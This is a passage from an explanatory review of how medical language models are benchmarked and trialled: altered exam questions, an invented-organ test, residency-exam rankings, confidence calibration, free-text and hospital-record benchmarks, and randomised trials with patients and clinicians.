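Another approach is to remove the remembered answer from a question's options. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the altered questions and kept the 68 for which this was now the right choice. Six models answered both versions and could reason before choosing.

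| Model | Original questions | Right answer replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (open-weight) | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | 80.9% | 42.6% |

(The paper's text assigns three of the falls to different models, but the counts in its table add up.)

A model that truly reasons could still do worse when the correct answer is "None of the other answers", although Bedi and colleagues argue that it should do equally well on both versions. To choose that answer, a model has to reject every other option with confidence, which is harder than recognising a good one. In the sample case, it would have to rule out folate deficiency instead of just preferring B12. People would probably find this harder too, but the study has no human scores. The study does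 show that most of these models often chose a wrong option when the right one was missing. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason, did so least.

"None of the other answers" is also correct on every question in the test, so a model that always chose it would score 100%. Lasik and colleagues saw something similar when they made the same change to thousands of questions from the Polish examinations. MediPhi, a small medical model, scored 33.5% on the original questions from the doctors' final examination and 61.0% after the change. On the English version of the same examination, its score fell from 63.5% to 20.1%. Its Polish score rose because it favoured the new option. The test should therefore include questions that keep their original correct answer and have "None of the other answers" added as a wrong option.

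Most of the other models did much worse than in the smaller, earlier study. On the English version of the final examination, Qwen 3.5 122B fell from 89.0% to 57.0%, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 82.6% to 14.1%. The models had to answer with only a letter, without reasoning first. Llama's 42.6% in the earlier study suggests that reasoning helps a lot, although the questions were different. A program also altered the questions without a clinician checking each one. The clinician in the earlier study rejected 32 of 100 altered questions, so the new answer key may be wrong for some of the Polish ones.

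Researchers can also alter the patient's details. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) describes programs that add a misleading sentence to a question or change one measurement to an impossible value, such as a body temperature of 48°C. A careful doctor would question that temperature, so a model that gives the usual answer without comment may be matching the rest of the case to a familiar pattern.

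### Questions about an organ that does not exist

In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (2025), Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues ruled out memory by inventing an organ, the Glianorex. A physician wrote a short description of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the description into a textbook and then wrote multiple-choice questions, 488 in all, with French translations.

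The models averaged 63.8% on the test without seeing the textbooks. Two physicians each answered 100 of the questions and scored 27%, about the same as guessing.

To see where the models' advantage came from, Griot and colleagues gave another model, DeepSeek-V3, only the answer options. It scored 46.5%, compared with 70.1% when it could also read the questions. In its reasoning traces, it used exam technique, such as choosing the most specific answer, but it also made sensible inferences from real medicine, such as that an invented autoimmune disease would behave like known ones. Not all of the score therefore comes from tricks.

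These questions probably contain more clues than a real examination. Language models wrote them, and other language models may easily predict their choices. In the study by Singh and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 37.3% on multiple-choice questions without seeing any of the question text. That is well above chance but below DeepSeek-V3's 46.5%, although the two scores come from different models and different questions.

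The result is still a warning for developers who fine-tune on questions written by a language model, as the MeditronFO team did, because their models could learn patterns in how that model writes questions along with the medicine. Griot and colleagues tested two medical versions of Mistral 7B, Meerkat and Internist.ai, both trained partly or wholly on multiple-choice questions. Both did better than Mistral on questions about the invented organ in English, but not in French. Facts about real organs could have helped only indirectly, so the training seems to have improved their exam technique. Some of Meerkat's 22-point average gain on real examination questions may also come from better exam technique, but this experiment cannot show how much.

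### Rewording the question

A model that understands a question should give the same answer when only the wording changes. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) tested five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on 200 questions from each of MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. Each question appeared in five versions: the original, one in formal language, one in plain language, one that told the model to answer as a physician, and one with almost no instructions.

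The consistency score is the share of the five replies that match the most common one. If a model answers A, B, B, B and A, its consistency is 3/5, or 0.6. Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) was the most consistent model, at 0.85 to 0.89, but the least accurate, at 33.0% to 43.5%. It gave the same wrong answer to all five versions of 77 of the 200 MedQA questions. Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) was less consistent but more accurate. A high consistency score therefore doesn't show that a model knows the answers, since a model that always chose A would be perfectly consistent.

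Telling the models to answer as a physician lowered their accuracy, by as much as 21.5 points for Phi-3 Mini on MedQA. These models are old, and Hariprasad limited replies to 10 tokens, which left no room for reasoning. Current models may be much less sensitive to such prompts.

Newer models can still be sensitive to the instructions around a question. Lasik and colleagues found that models tended to copy a sample answer included in an earlier prompt for the Polish examinations. A simpler prompt that allowed only valid letters raised the score of the medical model Meditron3-70B from 16.8% to 55.8%, and that of Qwen 3.5 9B from 42.9% to 63.1%. Almost all of Qwen's gain came from the two English examinations, where it had scored 2.4% and 1.1% with the old prompt. Guessing among five options would be expected to score 20%, so those results suggest unreadable answers rather than a lack of knowledge.

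In a study cited by Griot and colleagues, swapping brand and generic drug names lowered scores by up to 10%. Doctors have to know both names, so this is a fair test of knowledge. Another simple check is to shuffle the answer options, as Warner and colleagues did.

### MedGemma and Gemma on altered questions

Lasik and colleagues tested both MedGemma 27B and its starting model, Gemma 3 27B. Their seven sets of questions come from five Polish examinations and the English versions of two of them.

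| Test | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions, average of seven sets | 59.2% | 60.0% |
| Open-ended questions, average of seven sets | 46.8% | 43.3% |
| English final examination, right answer replaced | 74.6% → 15.7% | 76.4% → 14.5% |
| English final examination, list all correct statements | 68.1% → 46.1% | 70.1% → 13.7% |

MedGemma's lead of more than ten points on MedQA shrinks to less than one point on the original Polish questions. Language explains only part of this, because MedGemma led by only two points on the English questions in the table. Google's training may have suited American examinations in particular. It may also have taught MedGemma to reason before answering, which would not help when the model could reply only with a letter. Repeating the test with reasoning allowed would help separate these explanations.

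The altered questions give little sign that MedGemma relies more on the options than Gemma does. When the right answer was missing, both models did about equally badly. Gemma's lead on open-ended questions comes mostly from the pharmacists' examination, and without that set it falls from 3.5 points to about 1. Every score on that set is a multiple of 1/21, which suggests that it has only 21 questions.

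MedGemma probably did poorly when it had to list the correct statements because of the format. The smaller Gemma 3 12B had a similar problem, but only in Polish. In this format, it scored 41.3% on the English final examination and 2.6% on the Polish one, though it scored 57.7% on the original versions of the same Polish questions.

Physicians' ratings are more favourable to medical training. According to *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, three physicians rated each model's answers to open-ended medical questions. They judged 15.4% of MedGemma 4B's answers inaccurate, compared with 18.5% for Gemma 3 4B, a reduction of about 17%. On MedQA, MedGemma 4B made 28% fewer errors than Gemma 3 4B. The questions and grading differ, but some of the benefit seems to remain when there are no options to choose from.

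## Judging what the score says about clinical use

A score of 89% on MedQA is a reason to use a model with patients only if several other things are also true. Written out in full, the argument from the score to the clinic has five premises:

1. The score reflects medical knowledge, rather than clues in the options or memorised answers.
2. A model that can answer the questions can apply the same knowledge to real patients' records.
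3. Its reasons are sound, and its confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong.
4. Doctors or patients who use the model make better decisions than they would without it.
5. Those decisions improve patients' health.

The experiments with missing and altered answer options suggest that the first premise is partly true. An examination cannot test the last two and usually gives little information about the other two.

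### The case for examinations

Nearly any clinical use requires medical knowledge. For example, a model can't help the woman with tingling feet if it can't link nerve damage to a lack of vitamin B12. A low score is therefore a good reason to reject a model, provided that the scoring program could read its answers.

Examinations are also practical. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* that benchmarks allow cheap, repeatable comparisons between models and over time. A developer can score a new model on MedQA without recruiting doctors or patients, and clinicians already know roughly what passing the licensing examination means.

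For people, though, the examination is only part of a longer process. A candidate has spent years examining patients under supervision, and can look at a rash or notice that a patient is frightened. Researchers have also checked licensing scores against doctors' later careers. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* that there is no compelling reason to assume the scores mean the same thing for language models.

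### Whether MedQA predicts performance on real cases

A test has construct validity if it measures what people use it to measure. Psychologists developed the idea because they cannot observe intelligence or depression directly. To validate a depression questionnaire, for example, they compare its scores with psychiatrists' diagnoses and check that its questions cover the whole condition, not just poor sleep.

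Alaa and colleagues tried the same approach on MedQA. For each question, they found ten doctors' notes from a large academic hospital in which the treatment plan included the drug or diagnosis that was the correct answer. They then tested models on both the questions and the matching cases.

| Model | MedQA | Real cases | Real cases, if right on MedQA | Real cases, if wrong on MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
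| PMY MedLlama (medical) | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama (medical) | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

The last column is a calculation from the other three, which assumes that every question had the same number of cases.

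Alaa and colleagues conclude that a correct MedQA answer is a weak predictor of performance on real cases, because the fourth column is not much higher than the third. But the third column includes the cases in the fourth, so it is fairer to compare cases whose matching MedQA question the model got right with those whose question it got wrong. Four of the seven models scored at least 27 points higher on the first group.

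MedQA does much worse at ranking the models. Across the seven, MedQA scores and scores on real cases are almost uncorrelated, and Llama 3, which came sixth on MedQA, did best on the real cases. Seven models are too few to be conclusive, and GPT-4 often gave no answer to the real notes, which probably explains some of its low score. The matching was also crude, because two patients who need the same drug can be very different.

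There are good reasons to expect a gap. The real cases had no answer options. Hospital notes also mention many more medical concepts than MedQA questions do, and most of those concepts are irrelevant to the decision. MedQA also has more questions about diagnosis than about treatment.

The problem extends beyond medicine. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that claims can be poorly supported when a task is only weakly linked to the ability it is meant to measure.

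### Four open models on the Spanish residency examination

Every doctor who wants to train as a specialist in Spain takes the same annual examination, the MIR, then chooses a specialty and hospital in order of rank. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models on 1,552 questions from the eight examinations of 2018 to 2025. All four ran on a single 48-gigabyte chip of the kind a hospital could own. They answered in Spanish, giving only the number of an option, without reasoning first.

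The examination gives 3 points for a right answer, takes away 1 for a wrong one and gives nothing for a blank. If a candidate has a probability *p* of being right, answering is worth on average

3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1

points, which is more than zero whenever *p* is above 1/4. A random guess among four options is worth exactly nothing.

| Model | Right answers, all years | Estimated rank, 2023 | Estimated rank, 2024 |
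|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 75.8% | 1,628 (561 to 3,687) | 626 (233 to 2,025) |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.6% | 2,284 (643 to 4,189) | 719 (233 to 2,398) |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 73.5% | 3,029 (1,198 to 5,226) | 1,387 (250 to 3,883) |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.1% | 6,212 (4,058 to 7,962) | 4,843 (2,201 to 7,219) |

In 2023, MedGemma's rank would have been high enough for cardiology, and Gemma's would have been high enough for 43 of the 45 specialties. Even Qwen3-8B's rank would have been high enough for 22. All three models rank well among real candidates, which is a clearer finding than a comparison with the 87% expert score.

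The ranks are rough estimates because Spain's health ministry no longer publishes individual results. The researchers based them on press reports of the scores and ranks in each specialty, and had to assume a typical academic record, which counts for 10% of a candidate's mark. A net score of 130.7 gives a rank of 3,029 in 2023 and 626 in 2024. The 2024 examination may have been harder, but the estimate for that year also rests on only 45 data points, and Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues call it optimistic.

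The study also includes a check for contamination, because candidates took the 2025 examination on 24 January 2026, after the release of all four models. Each model scored 1.2 to 4.9 points higher on that examination than on the older papers. The 2025 examination may have been easier, but the result gives no sign that the models depended on memorised questions.

### Confidence and blank answers

A model could pass doubtful cases to a doctor if its confidence indicated when it might be wrong. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen option relative to the other options.

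All four models were overconfident. Their average confidence ranged from 91% to 99%, while they answered only 62% to 76% of the questions correctly. Their confidence was still informative. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the three larger models were more confident in the right one about 80% of the time. This measure, called AUROC, is 50% when confidence is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and 100% when it separates them perfectly.

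The researchers then let each model leave questions blank. They sorted a model's answers on seven examinations into ten groups by confidence and used the share of right answers in each group to decide whether the model should answer each question on the eighth. A raw confidence score can't guide this choice, because the highest of four probabilities that add up to 1 is never below 1/4.

The models answered every question. Across all years, 38.7% of Gemma's least confident tenth of answers were correct, which is well above 25% and earned about half a point per question. The exam's scoring rule is so lenient that a candidate who is poor at judging what they know loses nothing by answering everything.

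A clinic needs a much stricter rule for when a model should answer. If a right answer does *a* units of good and a wrong one does *b* units of harm, the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds *b*/(*a* + *b*). When a mistake does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is 90%. Referring a few doubtful cases to a doctor would not bring these models close to it. If Gemma passed on the tenth of questions it was least confident about, its accuracy would rise only from 75.8% on all questions to about 80% on the rest.

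MedGemma's medical training did not make its confidence scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC differed from Gemma's by only 0.2 points, with an interval from −2.5 to 2.8. MedGemma was also 2.3 points less accurate than Gemma, a difference of about 36 questions that is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.027). Its average confidence was 4.7 points lower, a larger drop than in accuracy, so it was less overconfident. A hospital could reduce Gemma's overconfidence in much the same way by using questions with known answers to rescale its confidence scores.

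Together with the Polish results, in which MedGemma led by less than a point, the study shows that a gain of more than ten points on MedQA can disappear on another country's examination. The loss of accuracy does not prove that medical training does harm. Both models had to answer without reasoning, which may have put MedGemma at a disadvantage, and the study used the version of MedGemma that reads images, which also did worse than the text-only version on MedQA. On the 2025 examination, MedGemma was a point ahead, a difference well within chance.

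### Unsound reasons and unused images

A model can also answer correctly but give faulty medical reasoning. For 108 of the Spanish questions, physicians had published comments explaining why particular options were wrong. The models gave a one-sentence reason for accepting or rejecting each option, and another model, Llama 3.3 70B, compared those reasons with the physicians' comments.

| Model | Right answers checked | With at least one unsound rejection |
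|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60 | 38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79 | 19% |
| MedGemma 27B | 72 | 15% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67 | 13% |

In one case, an ex-smoker with lung disease had developed clubbing, a swelling of the fingertips. MedGemma correctly chose lung cancer, but it rejected pulmonary fibrosis on the grounds that this disease does not usually cause clubbing. Pulmonary fibrosis is a classic cause of clubbing, so the explanation would have misled a student even though the answer was correct.

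The models' confidence was just as high for these answers as for the ones with sound reasons. MedGemma and Gemma differed by about two answers, so medical training made no visible difference here either.

The judge also made mistakes. Gemma rejected the statement that a patient was unlikely to have much protein in the urine, explaining that this was likely. The physician gave the same reason, but the judge marked Gemma's explanation wrong, and did the same to two other models. No physician has checked the judge's decisions overall, so the true rates could be lower. Asking for reasons also changed the answers, lowering Gemma's accuracy on these questions from 77% to 62%.

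The researchers used another 171 questions to test whether Gemma and MedGemma made use of images. Each question came with its own image, with no image, or with one from a different question.

| Model | Correct image | No image | Wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 69.6% | 67.3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 62.6% | 64.9% | 63.2% |

A hospital that wants help with X-rays would learn almost nothing from these scores. More than half of the questions could be answered from the text alone. The images changed 13% to 20% of the answers, but about as often for the worse as for the better.

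The study tested four models from 2025, using one prompt and no extended reasoning. Larger models, or ones that reason before answering, may be better at detecting their own limits. The researchers ran the two Gemma models at 8-bit precision and the Qwen models at 16-bit, but this does not affect the comparison between Gemma and MedGemma.

### Free-text replies and everyday tasks

HealthBench comes closer to how people use a chatbot. The model writes the next reply in a conversation about health, and a judge model checks it against a list of criteria. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar test in Chinese, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, typically 11 for each. For the woman with tingling feet, a criterion might be that the reply advises a blood test for vitamin B12.

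HealthBench can detect improvements that examinations miss, such as MedPsy's 11-point gain from supervised fine-tuning. But the score depends heavily on which model acts as judge. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) had two judges grade the same Qwen2.5 7B replies to 500 HealthBench conversations. The official judge, GPT-4.1, gave them 24.7%, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini gave them 42.0%. Models' scores can therefore be compared only when they come from the same judge.

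*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) criticises HealthBench's criteria for rewarding exhaustive, cautious replies, which may suit an advice line for patients better than an assistant for a busy doctor. HealthBench Professional, the version on which LingSante did well, has 525 cases based on clinicians' queries. *InclusionMed* (2026) adjusts its scores for length because longer replies can influence automatic grading.

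Gong and colleagues note that leading models score 84% to 90% on examinations but about 60% on HealthBench, and they treat the difference as a gap between knowledge and practice. However, an examination score is the share of questions answered correctly, while a HealthBench score is based on how many criteria the model's responses meet. A missed criterion may be a minor detail or a warning to call an ambulance, so a score of 60% does not mean that the model mishandled 40% of its patients.

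MedHELM covers a much wider range of hospital work. Its developers asked 29 clinicians to review a list of medical tasks, then assembled 37 benchmarks, 12 of which use new sets of real health records. They tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025.

| Kind of work | Example | Range of average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Communication with patients | Writing care instructions | 0.76 to 0.89 |
| Clinical notes | Recording a visit | 0.74 to 0.85 |
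| Research | Analysing clinical data | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| Clinical decisions | Listing possible diagnoses | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| Administration | Assigning billing codes | 0.53 to 0.63 |

The benchmarks use different scoring methods, so a lower score does not always mean worse performance. The pattern of scores is still useful to a hospital, because a model that writes good notes may be poor at billing codes, and the hospital could not learn this from a MedQA score.

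DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with no medical specialisation, won 66% of its comparisons with the other models, tying for first place. Llama 3.3 70B won only 30%. The researchers also tried three small open models, including MedGemma 4B, on the public benchmarks. They did reasonably well on some writing tasks, but none scored more than about 9% at calculating medical values from a patient's notes.

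Three language models graded the free-text answers in MedHELM. On 56 answers that clinicians also rated, the models agreed with the clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other (0.47 versus 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement). Neither figure is high, which suggests that some of the disagreement comes from the task itself.

### Decisions from hospital records

The first large test of open models on hospital records gave poor results. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) used the records of 2,400 emergency patients whose abdominal pain had one of four common causes, such as appendicitis. On 80 of these patients, with all the information supplied, doctors were 16 to 25 percentage points more accurate than models based on Llama 2.

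The models did worse still when they themselves had to request each examination and test. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy fell from 58.8% to 45.5%. The model also misread laboratory results, correctly identifying only 26.5% of the low ones, even though the prompt gave the normal range. The two medical models, Meditron and Clinical Camel, were no better overall than the general ones and could not follow the instructions for the longer task. All of these models are now obsolete, so the figures are little evidence about current ones, but the study shows that a model with a passing examination score could still be far from competent on a ward.

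MR-Bench, which Ren and colleagues built from 1,000 hospital admissions, gives a more recent comparison. The model reads a patient's history, allergies, diagnoses and current medicines, and must identify either a medicine that the researchers removed from the prescription list or the procedures the patient had. Each question has eight options, and more than one can be right. Some of the wrong medicines would interact dangerously with the right one.

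Ren and colleagues tested medical models and their starting models on both MedQA and MR-Bench, so readers can see whether gains on one benchmark carry over to the other.

| Medical model | Starting model | MedQA | MR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 46.2% → 59.7% | 37.1% → 26.9% |
| m1 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 58.2% → 71.9% | 40.4% → 39.1% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 58.2% → 66.4% | 40.4% → 41.0% |
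| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8% → 72.3% | 28.5% → 37.3% |
| AlphaMed 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8% → 70.5% | 28.5% → 37.1% |
| Med42-v2 8B | Llama 3 8B | 53.0% → 56.2% | 29.9% → 41.7% |

Gains on MedQA poorly predicted gains on MR-Bench, which uses hospital records. MedGemma and m1 each scored more than 13 points above their starting models on MedQA but below them on MR-Bench. Med42 gained only 3 points on MedQA but almost 12 on MR-Bench.

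Medical training helped the Llama models, though it may partly have taught them to handle the format. MedGemma's decline may also be due to format, since its larger version did very badly on the Polish examinations when it had to list every correct statement. Qwen3-8B scored 43.6% with no medical specialisation, slightly higher than any of the medical models, so the choice of starting model mattered at least as much as the medical training.

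The best model in the study, GPT-5, scored 64.1%. That number is hard to interpret without a score for doctors. The answer key also records what the hospital did, and another doctor might reasonably have chosen a different medicine.

These tests mostly require a model to choose or explain an answer. Some newer ones require it to do work inside a record system. *PhysicianBench* (2026), for example, has 100 such tasks from 21 subspecialties. A panel of 11 physicians reviewed the tasks.

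### Conversations with patients

A licensing question includes every relevant fact, but a real patient may not mention that her feet tingle unless someone asks. *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) introduced CRAFT-MD to test whether a model can draw out such facts. One model plays a patient, and the model under test has to ask questions before giving a diagnosis.

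All four models in one study did well on examination-style questions and worse in conversation, according to Harvard Medical School, where some of the researchers work. Gong and colleagues cite a drop from 82% on written cases to 62.7% in conversations. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* describes a similar drop on neurosurgery board questions.

Real people are harder to help than simulated ones. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of everyday medical situations. The participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or any source they would normally use at home.

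| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People with a chatbot did no better at choosing what to do than people without one, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

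Part of the trouble was that people left out necessary information, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The models also mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, and many participants then left it out of their final answer. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

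Bean and colleagues then scored the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored more than 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. Tests with simulated patients also poorly predicted which situations people would find difficult. This weakens the case for using CRAFT-MD instead of testing with people, although CRAFT-MD remains useful for finding models that fail even in simple conversations.

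The participants were not ill and might have tried harder if they had been. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask users better questions. But Llama 3 named a relevant condition 99.2% of the time on its own, so giving it more medical knowledge could hardly have helped its users.

### Trials with clinicians

Doctors do not always benefit from using a model either, though they should be better at it than the public. In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, those with access to a language model scored 76% on written cases, compared with 74% for those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided group, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

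A trial in kidney medicine had a more positive result. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, were given difficult written cases. Doctors who saw suggestions from GPT-5 included the right diagnosis among their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for those who worked without them. GPT-5 alone did so 77.1% of the time.

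In 178 cases the doctors started with the wrong diagnosis and GPT-5 suggested the right one, but they corrected only 85 of them, about half. They very rarely gave up a right answer because of a wrong suggestion. The benefit could be smaller in ordinary practice, because the comparison group had no other reference sources.

Training and system design seem to matter. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial in a lower-middle-income country in which doctors first took a course on using AI. They scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for the control group.

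None of these trials involved real patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that did, in 16 clinics in Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without a tool based on GPT-4o. The tool read each record as the officer wrote it and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice.

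The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms, a missed diagnosis or an unplanned transfer to a hospital. It occurred in 2.2% of 4,693 patients with the tool and 2.0% of 4,654 without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The result is compatible with a modest benefit or none. The trial was designed to detect a halving of failures.

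The tool did improve the written records. Reviewers were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes of officers who used it. The tool cost about four cents per patient, less than the clinics saved on antibiotics.

Officers often ignored advice that might have led to better decisions, and this was a more common problem than unsafe advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of the advice to be safe or mostly safe. The officers fully followed it in only 19.5% of cases, and the panel considered their choice to follow it or not unjustified in 71.6%.

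Trials of this kind are still rare. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 review of 4,609 clinical studies of language models that found only 19 randomised trials among those with real-world data. The kidney and Kenyan trials both used closed models, so they provide no direct evidence about a fine-tuned open model.

### What a hospital should test before use

A hospital should first choose one job, such as drafting discharge letters, and test the model on that. The hospital's own past records are the best source of test cases. Alaa and colleagues suggest that hospitals could also use their records to check public benchmarks, reporting only the results to keep patient data private.

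The test cases should contain only what staff knew at the time. A discharge summary often includes the final diagnosis, so Ren and colleagues took only the patient's history, allergies and medicines on admission from the notes. Clinicians should agree on the acceptable answers before they see the model's answers.

The hospital should compare the medical model with the model it was fine-tuned from and at least one newer general model, using the same cases and the language its staff use. The word "medical" in a model's name is weak evidence that it will perform better. TechTarget reports a 2026 study in which three general models beat two specialised clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on several medical benchmarks, though all five systems were closed.

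Detecting rare, dangerous errors takes a larger test than measuring average quality. If a model makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of cases, a test with 100 cases has a 37% chance of missing the problem (0.99^100). With 300 cases, the chance falls to about 5%. Finding no dangerous mistakes in 300 cases therefore suggests only that the rate is below roughly 1%. A 1% rate may be too high for prescribing but acceptable for a draft that a doctor will read.

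If the model will pass doubtful cases to staff, the hospital should measure how many errors remain in the cases the model answers itself. It should set the threshold for passing cases on using one group of cases and check it on another. If the model reads images, repeating the test with the images removed or swapped is an easy way to find out whether it uses them.

The last stage should involve the people who will use the system. A hospital can first run the model in the background, where its advice cannot affect care, and then give it to a small group of staff. The hospital should record whether they follow good advice and catch bad advice. It should repeat at least the tests on past cases after any change to the weights, compression or prompt.

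### What developers and regulators say

Developers may release a medical model's weights without offering the model for treating patients. Ant, for example, calls its two smaller LingSante models research models. The MIT licence on the largest LingSante model permits commercial use but does not guarantee that the model is safe. A hospital that downloads the weights, or a company that sells hospitals a system based on them, has to produce its own evidence of safety.

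Regulators have said little about released weights as such. Gong and colleagues conclude that no model should yet work without human oversight. They also cite an analysis of 1,016 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised, none of which used a large language model as of 2024. That count is now old, and a hospital should check the current rules for its own country and intended use.

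The rules may also leave a gap. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the tool in the clinic trial was outside its remit. An ethics committee did approve the trial, and an independent board, which could recommend stopping it, reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients.
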